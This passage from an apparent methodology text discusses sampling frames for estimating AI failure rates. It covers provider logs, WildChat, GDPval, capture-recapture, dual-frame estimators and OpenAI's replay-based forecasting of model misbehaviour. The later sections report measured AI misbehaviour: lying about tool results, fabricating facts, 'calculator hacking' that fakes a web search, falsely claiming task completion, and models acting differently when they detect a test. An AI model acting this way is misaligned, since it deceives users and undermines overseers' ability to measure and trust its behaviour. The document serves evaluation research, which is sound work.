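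OpenAI now publishes regular statistics of this kind. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists further exclusions: people who opted out of model training, deleted conversations, and accounts that were deactivated or banned. Leaving out banned accounts is likely to make estimates of misuse too low. OpenAI weighted the messages so that each day's share of the sample matched its share of the traffic. This corrects for uneven sampling across days but not for the excluded users and conversations.

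#### Clio and the Anthropic Insights pilot

Anthropic studies its own traffic with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of the same name. A model extracts attributes such as the topic from each conversation. The tool then groups conversations with similar descriptions and labels each group. Analysts see the groups but never the conversations. On artificial data with known topics, Clio recovered the topic distribution with 94% accuracy. The first study covered a million conversations on the Free and Pro plans and excluded business customers.

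Until recently, only Anthropic's staff could use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

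Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a sampling frame made up only of conversations from individual plans (Free, Pro and Max), with no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and its sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. METR wants to estimate how much time coding agents save, but its sample excludes developers who use Claude Code through an employer's enterprise account. These developers may work on larger codebases or under stricter review, so their savings could be higher or lower.

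The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations on individual plans over a few weeks, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. The share might well be higher for business accounts, but the pilot has no data on them.

The results have other limits besides coverage. Anthropic warns against using the size of a free-form group to measure prevalence, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing went wrong. Outside researchers can't read the conversations to catch such errors. In each study, Anthropic also altered or removed groups covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations, whose descriptions revealed how users had got around its safeguards. The released data therefore can't be used to estimate how common those methods are.

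### Public collections, surveys and panels

Public datasets let researchers read the conversations themselves. WildChat is the usual choice, though its users lean towards casual and creative writing. The three groups in the Insights pilot tested their questions on WildChat first, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

The Washington Post drew its sample from another public source, the Internet Archive. According to the methodology quoted in *ChatGPT usage*, the newspaper downloaded 93,268 ChatGPT conversations and kept 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. Human reviewers classified a random 500 of these, with a margin of error of 4.36 points. That margin is correct for a simple random sample of 500 from 47,000 when the outcome is near 50%, but it doesn't account for differences between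 the archived conversations and ChatGPT use in general. People whose chats end up in a public archive are unlikely to be typical users.

Registries of AI incidents have a more basic limitation, because they list failures but not successful uses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that it samples public disclosures rather than deployed systems, and that its counts depend on who publishes. The largest share of its records comes from a single research site. A company that publishes its failures will look worse in such a registry than one that does not.

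*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that platform data lack a population denominator, so they can't show what share of people use AI. Surveys of the general population can, because they include people who don't use it. But these surveys often have few respondents from smaller groups. The same paper reports that 30% of people of other or multiple races use AI daily, based on only 112 respondents. Even if they were a simple random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 21% to 39%. Yin and Ogut similarly note that each wave of a worker survey is often too small to estimate rates for detailed occupations.

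Surveys and logs can also give different estimates of what people do with AI. Yin and Ogut cite a finding by the economist Alexander Bick and co-authors that the most common 5% of work tasks made up 57% of use in chat data but only 19% in a survey of workers. Part of the gap arises because classifiers assign too many chats to generic tasks such as editing documents. But self-reports have errors too, so the survey figure isn't necessarily right.

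| Frame | What it lists | What it leaves out | Does it contain the AI's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's logs | Conversations or messages on that provider's products | Other providers, and often business, opted-out and deleted use | Yes, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Public chat collections | Conversations that people donated or made public | Most private and professional use | Yes |
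| Incident registries | Publicly reported failures | Unreported failures and every use that went well | Sometimes |
| Population surveys | People, including non-users | Detailed tasks, and uses that people forget or never notice | No |
| Business surveys | Companies | Private use, and use that managers don't know about | No |
| Online panels | People who signed up for paid studies | Everyone who did not sign up | Only for tasks the researcher sets |
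| Occupational classifications | Jobs and the tasks they involve | Use outside work, and tasks newer than the list | No |

The frames that cover the population best contain no AI answers to grade, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate for all use will usually also need a frame that has answers but covers only part of the population.

### GDPval: a frame built from occupations

An evaluator can also start from the work people do, whether or not they already use AI for it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took this approach at OpenAI and built their frame in four steps:

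1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP).
2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. Within each sector, they kept the five or so occupations with the highest total wages that are also "predominantly digital".
3. To decide what counts as digital, they used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency.
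4. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote test tasks based on their own work and matched them to O\*NET's list.

The result was 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year.

This is more systematic than most benchmarks, because a reader can see which occupations were eligible and why. It also covers work that usage logs would miss because few people have tried AI on it yet. But selection is not random at any step. The rules include 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data with certainty and exclude the rest, so the coverage formula applies in full to the excluded occupations. Within an occupation, the experts chose which tasks to write. They may have preferred tasks that are easy to describe or that show their profession well, and nobody knows any task's inclusion probability.

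Patwardhan and colleagues list several kinds of work that they left out:

- manual work
- tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or proprietary software
- tasks that involve communication between people

Each GDPval prompt also supplies the full context, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is. If AI does worse on the work GDPval omits, an average over GDPval overstates how well AI would do across these occupations. The average gives all 44 occupations equal weight, regardless of how many people work in them or how often those people use AI. An evaluator who wants an average per worker or per hour worked has to reweight the results.

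Adding occupations to a task set broadens its coverage but can also change its difficulty. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, which adds 83 tasks to GDPval and raises the number of occupations covered by 36, to 80. The new tasks are deliberately harder, with a median estimated time of 4 hours for an expert, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks. If a model scored lower on GDPWorks, the cause could be the new occupations or the longer tasks. According to the paper, GDPWorks is not a GDP-weighted sample, and the paper's own results use only GDPval's 220 public tasks.

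Any sampling frame built from occupations also excludes personal use, which makes up most messages from consumer accounts if the ChatGPT study is roughly right.

### Why a complete list is hard even to define

It is often unclear what a complete list of AI use would contain. This is a worse problem than a telephone directory that omits some households, because a census could count those households.

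People and accounts do not match one to one. Among 170 users with complete data, Awan and colleagues found that 82.4% used at least two AI platforms, with an average of 2.83. Most of their respondents used AI daily and many worked in technology, so these figures are surely too high for the general public. But even moderate overlap can bias estimates. If half of all users have one account and a 1% failure rate, and the other half have three accounts and a 5% rate, the average across users is 3%. A random sample from a merged list of accounts would average 4%, because people with three accounts are three times as likely to enter it. Dividing each person's weight by their number of accounts would fix this, if they report the number correctly. Shared accounts cause the opposite problem, since a family with one login looks like a single heavy user.

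AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so one use can produce many log records. If a log covers 900 chats of one model call each and 100 agent tasks of 200 calls each, agents account for 10% of the uses but 96% of the calls. An evaluator who samples calls at random from this log will study almost only agents, often in the middle of a task. Grouping the calls back into tasks requires an identifier that the log may not have, and a rule for cases where one agent starts several others.

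When AI is built into another product, no single log shows the whole interaction. If a nurse uses record-keeping software that sends text to a language model, the model's provider may see only the software company as its customer. The software company can see the nurse but may not know exactly which version of the model answered. The nurse might not realise the software uses AI, and so would not mention it in a survey. Use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, may not be recorded in any central log. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve thousands of people and another may never be run.

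The population also changes while researchers study it. Yin and Ogut compared five releases of Anthropic's usage data, from December 2024 to February 2026. Between the first and the last, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking by AI exposure (how far AI can do or assist with an occupation's tasks). The share of conversations from computer and mathematical occupations rose from 28% to 36%, then fell to 32%. Yin and Ogut attribute the shifts mainly to changes in who used Claude and for what, as products such as Claude Code arrived, but the models also improved over the same period, so the cause is not certain. Whatever the cause, a sampling frame from early 2025 would poorly represent usage a year later.

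Researchers can narrow the target population until a sampling frame covers it. For example, "conversations on Claude's individual plans in April and May 2026" is a well-defined population that Anthropic can sample from. This removes the coverage error by definition, but the estimate then applies only to the narrower population, so a regulator who needs to know about hospitals would learn little from it.

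### Combining overlapping frames

If no single frame is complete, two together may be. The statistician H. O. Hartley worked out in 1962 how to combine them without counting the overlap twice. Suppose frame A is a provider's consumer logs and frame B is the traffic that employers record on their own networks. Some people use a consumer account at work, so their interactions appear in both. Every interaction then belongs to one of three groups: $a$ (only in A), $b$ (only in B) or $ab$ (in both). The evaluator draws a separate sample from each frame and estimates the total number of failures as

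$$\hat{Y} = \hat{Y}_a + p\,\hat{Y}_{ab}^{A} + (1-p)\,\hat{Y}_{ab}^{B} + \hat{Y}_b$$

Each sample gives an estimate of the failures in the overlap, and the formula averages the two with weights $p$ and $1-p$. Any fixed $p$ between 0 and 1 leaves the combined estimate unbiased. A sensible $p$ gives more weight to the more precise estimate.

The earlier example, with a million interactions in total, shows how this works.

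| Group | Interactions | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer logs only | 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 |
| Both frames | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 |
| Employers' records only | 300,000 | 6% | 18,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 32,000 |

The consumer logs alone would give a failure rate of 2%, and the employers' records alone would give 4.4%. Merging the two lists without removing duplicates would give 36,000 failures among 1.2 million records, or 3.0%. Hartley's estimator gives 3.2% on average.

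Combining the two frames works only under three conditions. Together, the frames must cover all AI use, and they would still miss a model running on someone's own laptop. The evaluator must be able to tell whether each sampled interaction also appears in the other frame. If the evaluator fails to recognise half the overlap in both samples, the estimate falls to about 3.1%. Both samples must also use the same definition of failure. The overlap offers a partial check on the last two conditions, because the two samples should give similar failure rates there. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, either the grading or the sorting of interactions into the overlap is wrong.

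The sorting may be the hardest part in practice. Providers and employers would have to ask users which other systems they use, or compare records that they have legal and commercial reasons not to share.

### Estimating how much no list contains

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many units are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With lists of people, the overlap plays the part of the marked animals. If the lists contain $N_1$ and $N_2$ people and share $N_{12}$, the estimated population is

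$$\hat{N} = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

If the first list includes 40% of everyone, it should also include about 40% of the people on the second list. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) gives four assumptions behind this reasoning. The population must not change between the lists, everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, the lists must be independent, and there must be no false or missed matches between them.

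AI users are very unlikely to meet the second assumption. Suppose a country has 1,000 heavy users, who each have an 80% chance of appearing on each of two lists, and 9,000 light users, who each have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 1,700 people, of whom about 730 will be on both. The formula gives $1{,}700^2/730$, or roughly 4,000 users, instead of 10,000. Heavy users make up about 640 of the 730 people on both lists, and this large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct 1,000 and 9,000, but the evaluator would have to know who is a heavy user and who is a light one, including among people who use several providers.

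In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) used the method to check how complete the frame of an AI evaluation was. The study tested which cafés, restaurants and bars AI assistants recommend in two areas of Bali, so its population was venues rather than users. The main list had 4,776 venues from Google. Pitenin compared it with 3,516 recent entries from Foursquare, another directory, and estimated that 1,789 venues appeared in both. A small-sample version of the formula gives a total of about 9,400 venues, so the main list covered about half.

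Matching had a large effect on this figure. Strict comparison of names missed many real matches. When Pitenin checked 120 Foursquare entries that it had left unmatched, 33% were on the Google list. By back-calculation, strict matching would have found an overlap of roughly 940 and put the total near 18,000, almost twice the corrected figure. The corrected figure is itself uncertain because it depends on those 120 checks, whose sampling error alone gives a range of about 8,400 to 10,700. Well-known venues are also more likely to be in both directories, which would make the estimate too low, while closed venues and remaining missed matches would make it too high. Matching people across AI providers would probably be harder, since people can use different email addresses and providers have good reason not to share those addresses.

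An estimate of the population's size supplies $W$ in the coverage formula, but not the failure rate among the missing units. Pitenin had separate evidence about the missing units. The assistants almost never named a venue that existed but was missing from the list, so it was reasonable to assume that they recommended none of the missing half. No assistant had recommended 85.6% of the listed venues, and under that assumption the share across all 9,400 rises to about 93%. The listed venues therefore clearly gave too low a share, though the size of the error was uncertain. Evaluators of AI failures rarely have such evidence, so they usually cannot tell whether uncovered users meet more failures or fewer.

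### Starting from organisations

Another partial solution is to list users only at the companies selected for the sample. Many countries keep a register of businesses, though none keeps a register of AI users. An evaluator can sample companies from the business register, ask each one for a list of the staff who use AI, and draw people from those lists.

Suppose the evaluator draws 200 of 10,000 companies at random and then 20 of the 500 AI users at one of them. Each of those users had an inclusion probability of

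$$\pi = \frac{200}{10{,}000} \times \frac{20}{500} = 0.0008$$

and so stands for 1,250 people in the estimate. The evaluator never needs a national list. A company also knows what software it buys, so it can often report AI built into other products, which a model provider's logs may not identify.

The method depends on companies agreeing to take part and on their lists being complete. If only 60 of the 200 agree, and those are the most confident in their AI systems, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Staff who use a personal account without permission will be missing from the list, and their use may carry the most risk. The frame also leaves out people who use AI only in private life. Adding a provider's consumer logs would cover some of them, and Hartley's estimator could combine the two frames.

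### Bounds for the uncovered share

When the evaluator has no data on the uncovered use, it is still possible to say how far it could move the answer. A failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the true overall rate must satisfy

$$(1-W)\,\bar{Y}_C \;\le\; \bar{Y} \;\le\; (1-W)\,\bar{Y}_C + W$$

The gap between the bounds equals $W$, the share of use that the logs don't cover, however many interactions the evaluator grades. If 30% of use is uncovered and the failure rate in the logs is 2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. Assumptions about the failure rate in uncovered use can narrow this range.

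| Assumption about uncovered use | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 31.4% |
| It fails at most five times as often as logged use | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| It fails at least as often, and at most five times as often | 2.0% | 4.4% |

These bounds treat the logged rate as known exactly. If the 2% came from 10,000 graded interactions, sampling error would widen the last row to about 1.7% to 5.0%. The uncovered share is usually uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the highest rate in the last row would be 5.2% instead of 4.4%, before sampling error.

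The same arithmetic can show how low the failure rate in the uncovered uses must be for the assistant to be acceptable. Suppose a hospital will accept the assistant only if it fails in less than 3% of all uses. The logged 70% contributes 1.4 percentage points, so the failure rate in the uncovered 30% must be below $1.6/0.3$, or about 5.3%. The hospital may be unable to measure that rate, but its staff can judge whether a rate below 5.3% is plausible, and a small test on the uncovered uses might settle the matter.

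Yin and Ogut put bounds on their estimate of the link between AI exposure and employment after ChatGPT's release. Using an exposure score built from Claude conversations, they estimate that employment was 0.14 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation more exposed. When they rescale the conversations so that each occupation counts in proportion to its share of the workforce, the estimate shrinks by 93%, to about 0.01 points, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the same rescaling shrinks the estimate by only 42%. They treat the original and rescaled estimates as the two ends of a range for the true effect.

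Rescaling corrects for having too many programmers and too few cooks in the data, but the programmers who use Claude may bring it different tasks from those that programmers in general do. Yin and Ogut's range depends on their assumption that this second distortion pushes the estimate in the same direction as the first. If it pushes the other way, the true effect could lie outside the range. They can't test the assumption because no survey that represents the workforce records how much time people spend on each task in as much detail as the platform data.

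## A test of sampling frames: replaying logged conversations

Evaluators rarely learn how much error a sampling frame introduced, because they have no measurement of the target population to check against. OpenAI has one for part of ChatGPT's traffic. In June 2026 it published *deployment simulation*, a method that forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer messages that people sent to the previous model. After the release, OpenAI grades a sample of the new model's real replies and compares its rate of misbehavior with the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes this comparison for three releases. The researchers also tested two other sampling frames against the same population, a set of prompts on which earlier models had failed and the public WildChat collection.

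### From logged message to forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, giving every eligible message the same chance. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a set of automated graders, one for each kind of misbehaviour, and run them on the new replies. The rate for each kind is the forecast.
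5. After the release, run the same graders on a sample of the model's real replies.

The estimand is the share of replies that contain a given misbehaviour, so long conversations and heavy users count for more.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The graders look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

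The researchers excluded business accounts, people who opted out of sharing their data, OpenAI employees, temporary chats, API requests, the coding product Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. People probably attach files more often for work than for casual chat, so excluding those conversations may tilt the sample further towards casual use.

### Random messages against past failures

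Before each release, OpenAI also tests models on what it calls Challenging Prompts, real messages that caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts and the random messages both come from ChatGPT traffic and differ mainly in how OpenAI selected them. The researchers asked which sample better predicted whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Nine categories and three releases gave 27 cases.

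| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Random messages right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The random sample did better on the large changes, which matter most for a release decision. Neither sample did much better than chance on the small ones.

Thirteen cases are few, and three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses have the same cause. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the set showed a tie at every release while the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 or more. Without the extremism cases, the random sample was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Still, in five of the 13 cases only the random sample was right, and in none were only the Challenging Prompts right.

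A set of past failures can mislead, as it did for violent wrongdoing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate in this category rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real traffic. A model can improve on ordinary prompts, which are far more numerous, while getting worse on a few hundred that are known to cause failures.

The Challenging Prompts also give no direct estimate of how common a failure is. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content on 29.4% of the relevant prompts, about 400 times the rate in real traffic. For self-harm the ratio was about 1,300, so no single conversion factor works. The researchers instead fitted a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models:

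$$\log(\text{real rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{rate on Challenging Prompts}) + \beta$$

A forecast based on a line through three points can easily be wrong. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the Challenging Prompts, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The replay predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. The replay was more accurate than the line for six of the nine categories.

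The statistical evidence for this advantage is modest. OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, and they beat the Challenging Prompts with a p-value of 0.13. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These gave a p-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had put the Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage, and the p-value rose to 0.047. They advise against treating the corrected result as confirmatory.

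### The previous model's rate as a rival forecast

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with actual rates for 20 categories at three releases, or 60 forecasts in all. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 would be off by that factor.

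These figures are less impressive than they look, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. A stricter test compares the simulation with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. On GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than that assumption. The table gives six of the 20 categories.

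| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the outcome, $K$ cases among $N$ sampled replies:

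$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either one. Of the about one million ways to assign plus and minus signs to the 20 differences, 66% favour the simulation at least as much as the observed differences do, which gives the reported p-value of 0.66.

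Common misbehaviours dominate this average. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it predicted that the rate would triple, and lost about as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of its overall deficit against the other method.

The researchers point out that the simulation's forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split is less informative than it seems, because the old rate is by definition a worse forecast the more the rate changes, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

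A developer deciding whether to release a model should worry most about failures that become more common. Rates rose in seven of those 11 categories, and the simulation's forecast was too low for all seven. For three of them (emotional reliance, mental health and calculator hacking), the forecast was below the old rate. Looking only at rates that rose makes low forecasts more likely to turn up, so this does not prove a general bias. But it suggests that developers should pay attention to a predicted rise and take little reassurance from a forecast of no change.

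### Tracing the errors

*Calculator hacking* is a form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers know of in the traffic they studied. Their automated search later found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

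Yet the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about a twentieth of the actual rate. Chance can't explain a gap of that size, because in 200,000 replies the actual rate would produce about 70 cases and the forecast rate three or four. A sample can reveal that a behaviour exists and still give a very poor estimate of how common it is.

The forecast could be wrong for two reasons. The messages might be out of date, since the replay used GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January to predict traffic in mid-March. Or the replay might not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT really runs, such as how its tools respond. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers messages from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ for the actual rate. Then

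$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{mix of conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}$$

The first factor compares old messages with new ones under the same replay software. The second compares replayed replies with real ones for the same model and traffic. Suppose a forecast is 10, the replay on new messages gives 20, and the actual rate is 80. The forecast is too low by a factor of 8, which is a factor of 2 from the mix of conversations times a factor of 4 from the replay. If the forecast is instead 40, the replay on new messages gives 20, and the actual rate is 40, the two factors cancel and the forecast is right only by luck.

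For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the replay environment, so in the terms of the background section they were errors of measurement rather than representation. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was roughly 21-fold, so the mix of conversations can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, and the replay accounts for at least a factor of eight.

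The researchers suspect that the main cause was their use of different software from the live product to generate replies, a problem they say they have since fixed. When OpenAI used the method for its next release, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, still warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates.

The mix of conversations also matters, and newer messages would probably help. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in what people asked can't fully explain the weekly variation.

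#### Simulated tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce for coding agents. One task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees. A third model had to pick out the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the model could not tell the two apart.

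A replay that is realistic for one model may be less realistic for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra took 34 actions that the monitor rated as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the previous model on the same tasks.

Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. This comparison is rough because the original traffic came from several older models. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so some of the improvement might not appear in real use. However, the improvement was about as large after OpenAI removed every task where either model expressed that suspicion.

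In ordinary chat, replayed conversations have so far been hard to tell from real ones. When asked to label conversations as real or as tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from standard evaluations.

### WildChat as a substitute frame

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat to test how much accuracy an evaluator loses by using an old, public frame. The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the results with the rates in real traffic.

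Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were also correct about which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were collected between April 2023 and May 2024, when people were using much weaker models. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

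Part of the loss may come from a difference in sampling units rather than the age of the data. The WildChat test counted each conversation once, using its last reply, while the ChatGPT sample drew individual messages.

A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors for the same method. Averaged over the deception-type categories, the error is a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. When the graders can't see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't, the figures are 4.0 and 3.1. The post adds GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three models, and Sheahan and Carroll say that some of their numbers differ for this reason. The categories also differ slightly. The post has 19, including biological risks, and the paper has 20, including sexual content involving minors and awareness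 of being tested. The paper's 2.44 average also covers disallowed content, which is part of the reason it is lower than the post's 3.6.

An average also doesn't show how far off a single forecast can be. In the post, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An auditor could use a forecast this accurate to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a company meets a limit of, say, 20 per 100,000.

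WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic use, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as the 3.6. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so errors 37 times as large would average at least 37, and these six make up most of the eight categories behind the 3.6. The 37 may come from averaging ratios in which a few near-zero counts produce enormous values. The score based on surprise, which handles rare events better, was also significantly worse for the six, so WildChat seems to be a poor frame for agentic failures, though how poor is uncertain.

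Even in this case, replaying WildChat conversations was of some use. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in the replays as in real use, although the conversations are much older than the behaviour.

Because WildChat is public, anyone can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of its prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches how often the models misbehave in use, and nobody can check that without access to the other companies' traffic.

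### Users, uses and customers outside the replay

A replay keeps each conversation as it happened with the old model and changes only the next reply, so it can't show what the user would have written back. If a new model is warmer, for example, people might confide in it more and have longer conversations, and emotional reliance might then develop over many messages. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

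The error decomposition gives some indirect evidence on users' reactions, since the GPT-5.4 messages came from people who were already using GPT-5.4. No rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5 when these messages replaced the older ones. But the sample covers only the second and third weeks after the release, when people may still have been using the new model much as they had used the old one.

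A bigger gap is that old conversations don't include new kinds of use. Suppose a new model can manage people's email, and this soon makes up 10% of its replies. If it misbehaves in 500 of every 100,000 email replies and 20 of every 100,000 others, the overall rate is 68 per 100,000, but replaying old traffic would forecast about 20. The four GPT-5 models were closely related, and the researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

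OpenAI also does not expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, unless evaluators oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour present in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. To rule out such a behaviour, the researchers had to assume that their search finds anything that appears at least ten times. The only test of that assumption used calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

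The check after release cannot reveal errors shared by the forecast and the outcome. The same graders produce both rates, so if they miss half of all harassment, the two rates can match while both are half the true figure. Both rates also exclude the same customers, such as businesses, so the comparison does not reveal coverage bias.

OpenAI's replays of coding tasks do not fill this gap, because the tasks come from its own staff. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes the replays as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

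## Dividing the population into strata and allocating the sample

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the whole population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Neyman recommended this method over hand-picked samples. The *allocation* is the rule that sets how many units come from each stratum. If medical questions and coding tasks are separate strata, for example, the evaluator chooses how many of each to sample, whereas in OpenAI's replay those numbers were left to chance.

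### The stratified mean and its variance

Let stratum $h$ hold a share $W_h$ of the population, and let $\bar{y}_h$ be the failure rate in a simple random sample of $n_h$ of its $N_h$ units. The stratified mean weights each stratum's result by its share:

$$\bar{y}_{st} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with inclusion probability $n_h/N_h$, so it is unbiased under any fixed allocation that takes at least one unit from every stratum. The samples are independent, so their variances add up:

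$$V(\bar{y}_{st}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)$$

Here $S_h$ is the standard deviation within stratum $h$. If the stratum's failure rate is $p_h$, then $S_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. The factor in brackets is almost 1 when the sample is a small part of the stratum, and the calculations below leave it out.

Only variation within strata appears in this formula. The population variance has a second part, which comes from differences between the strata:

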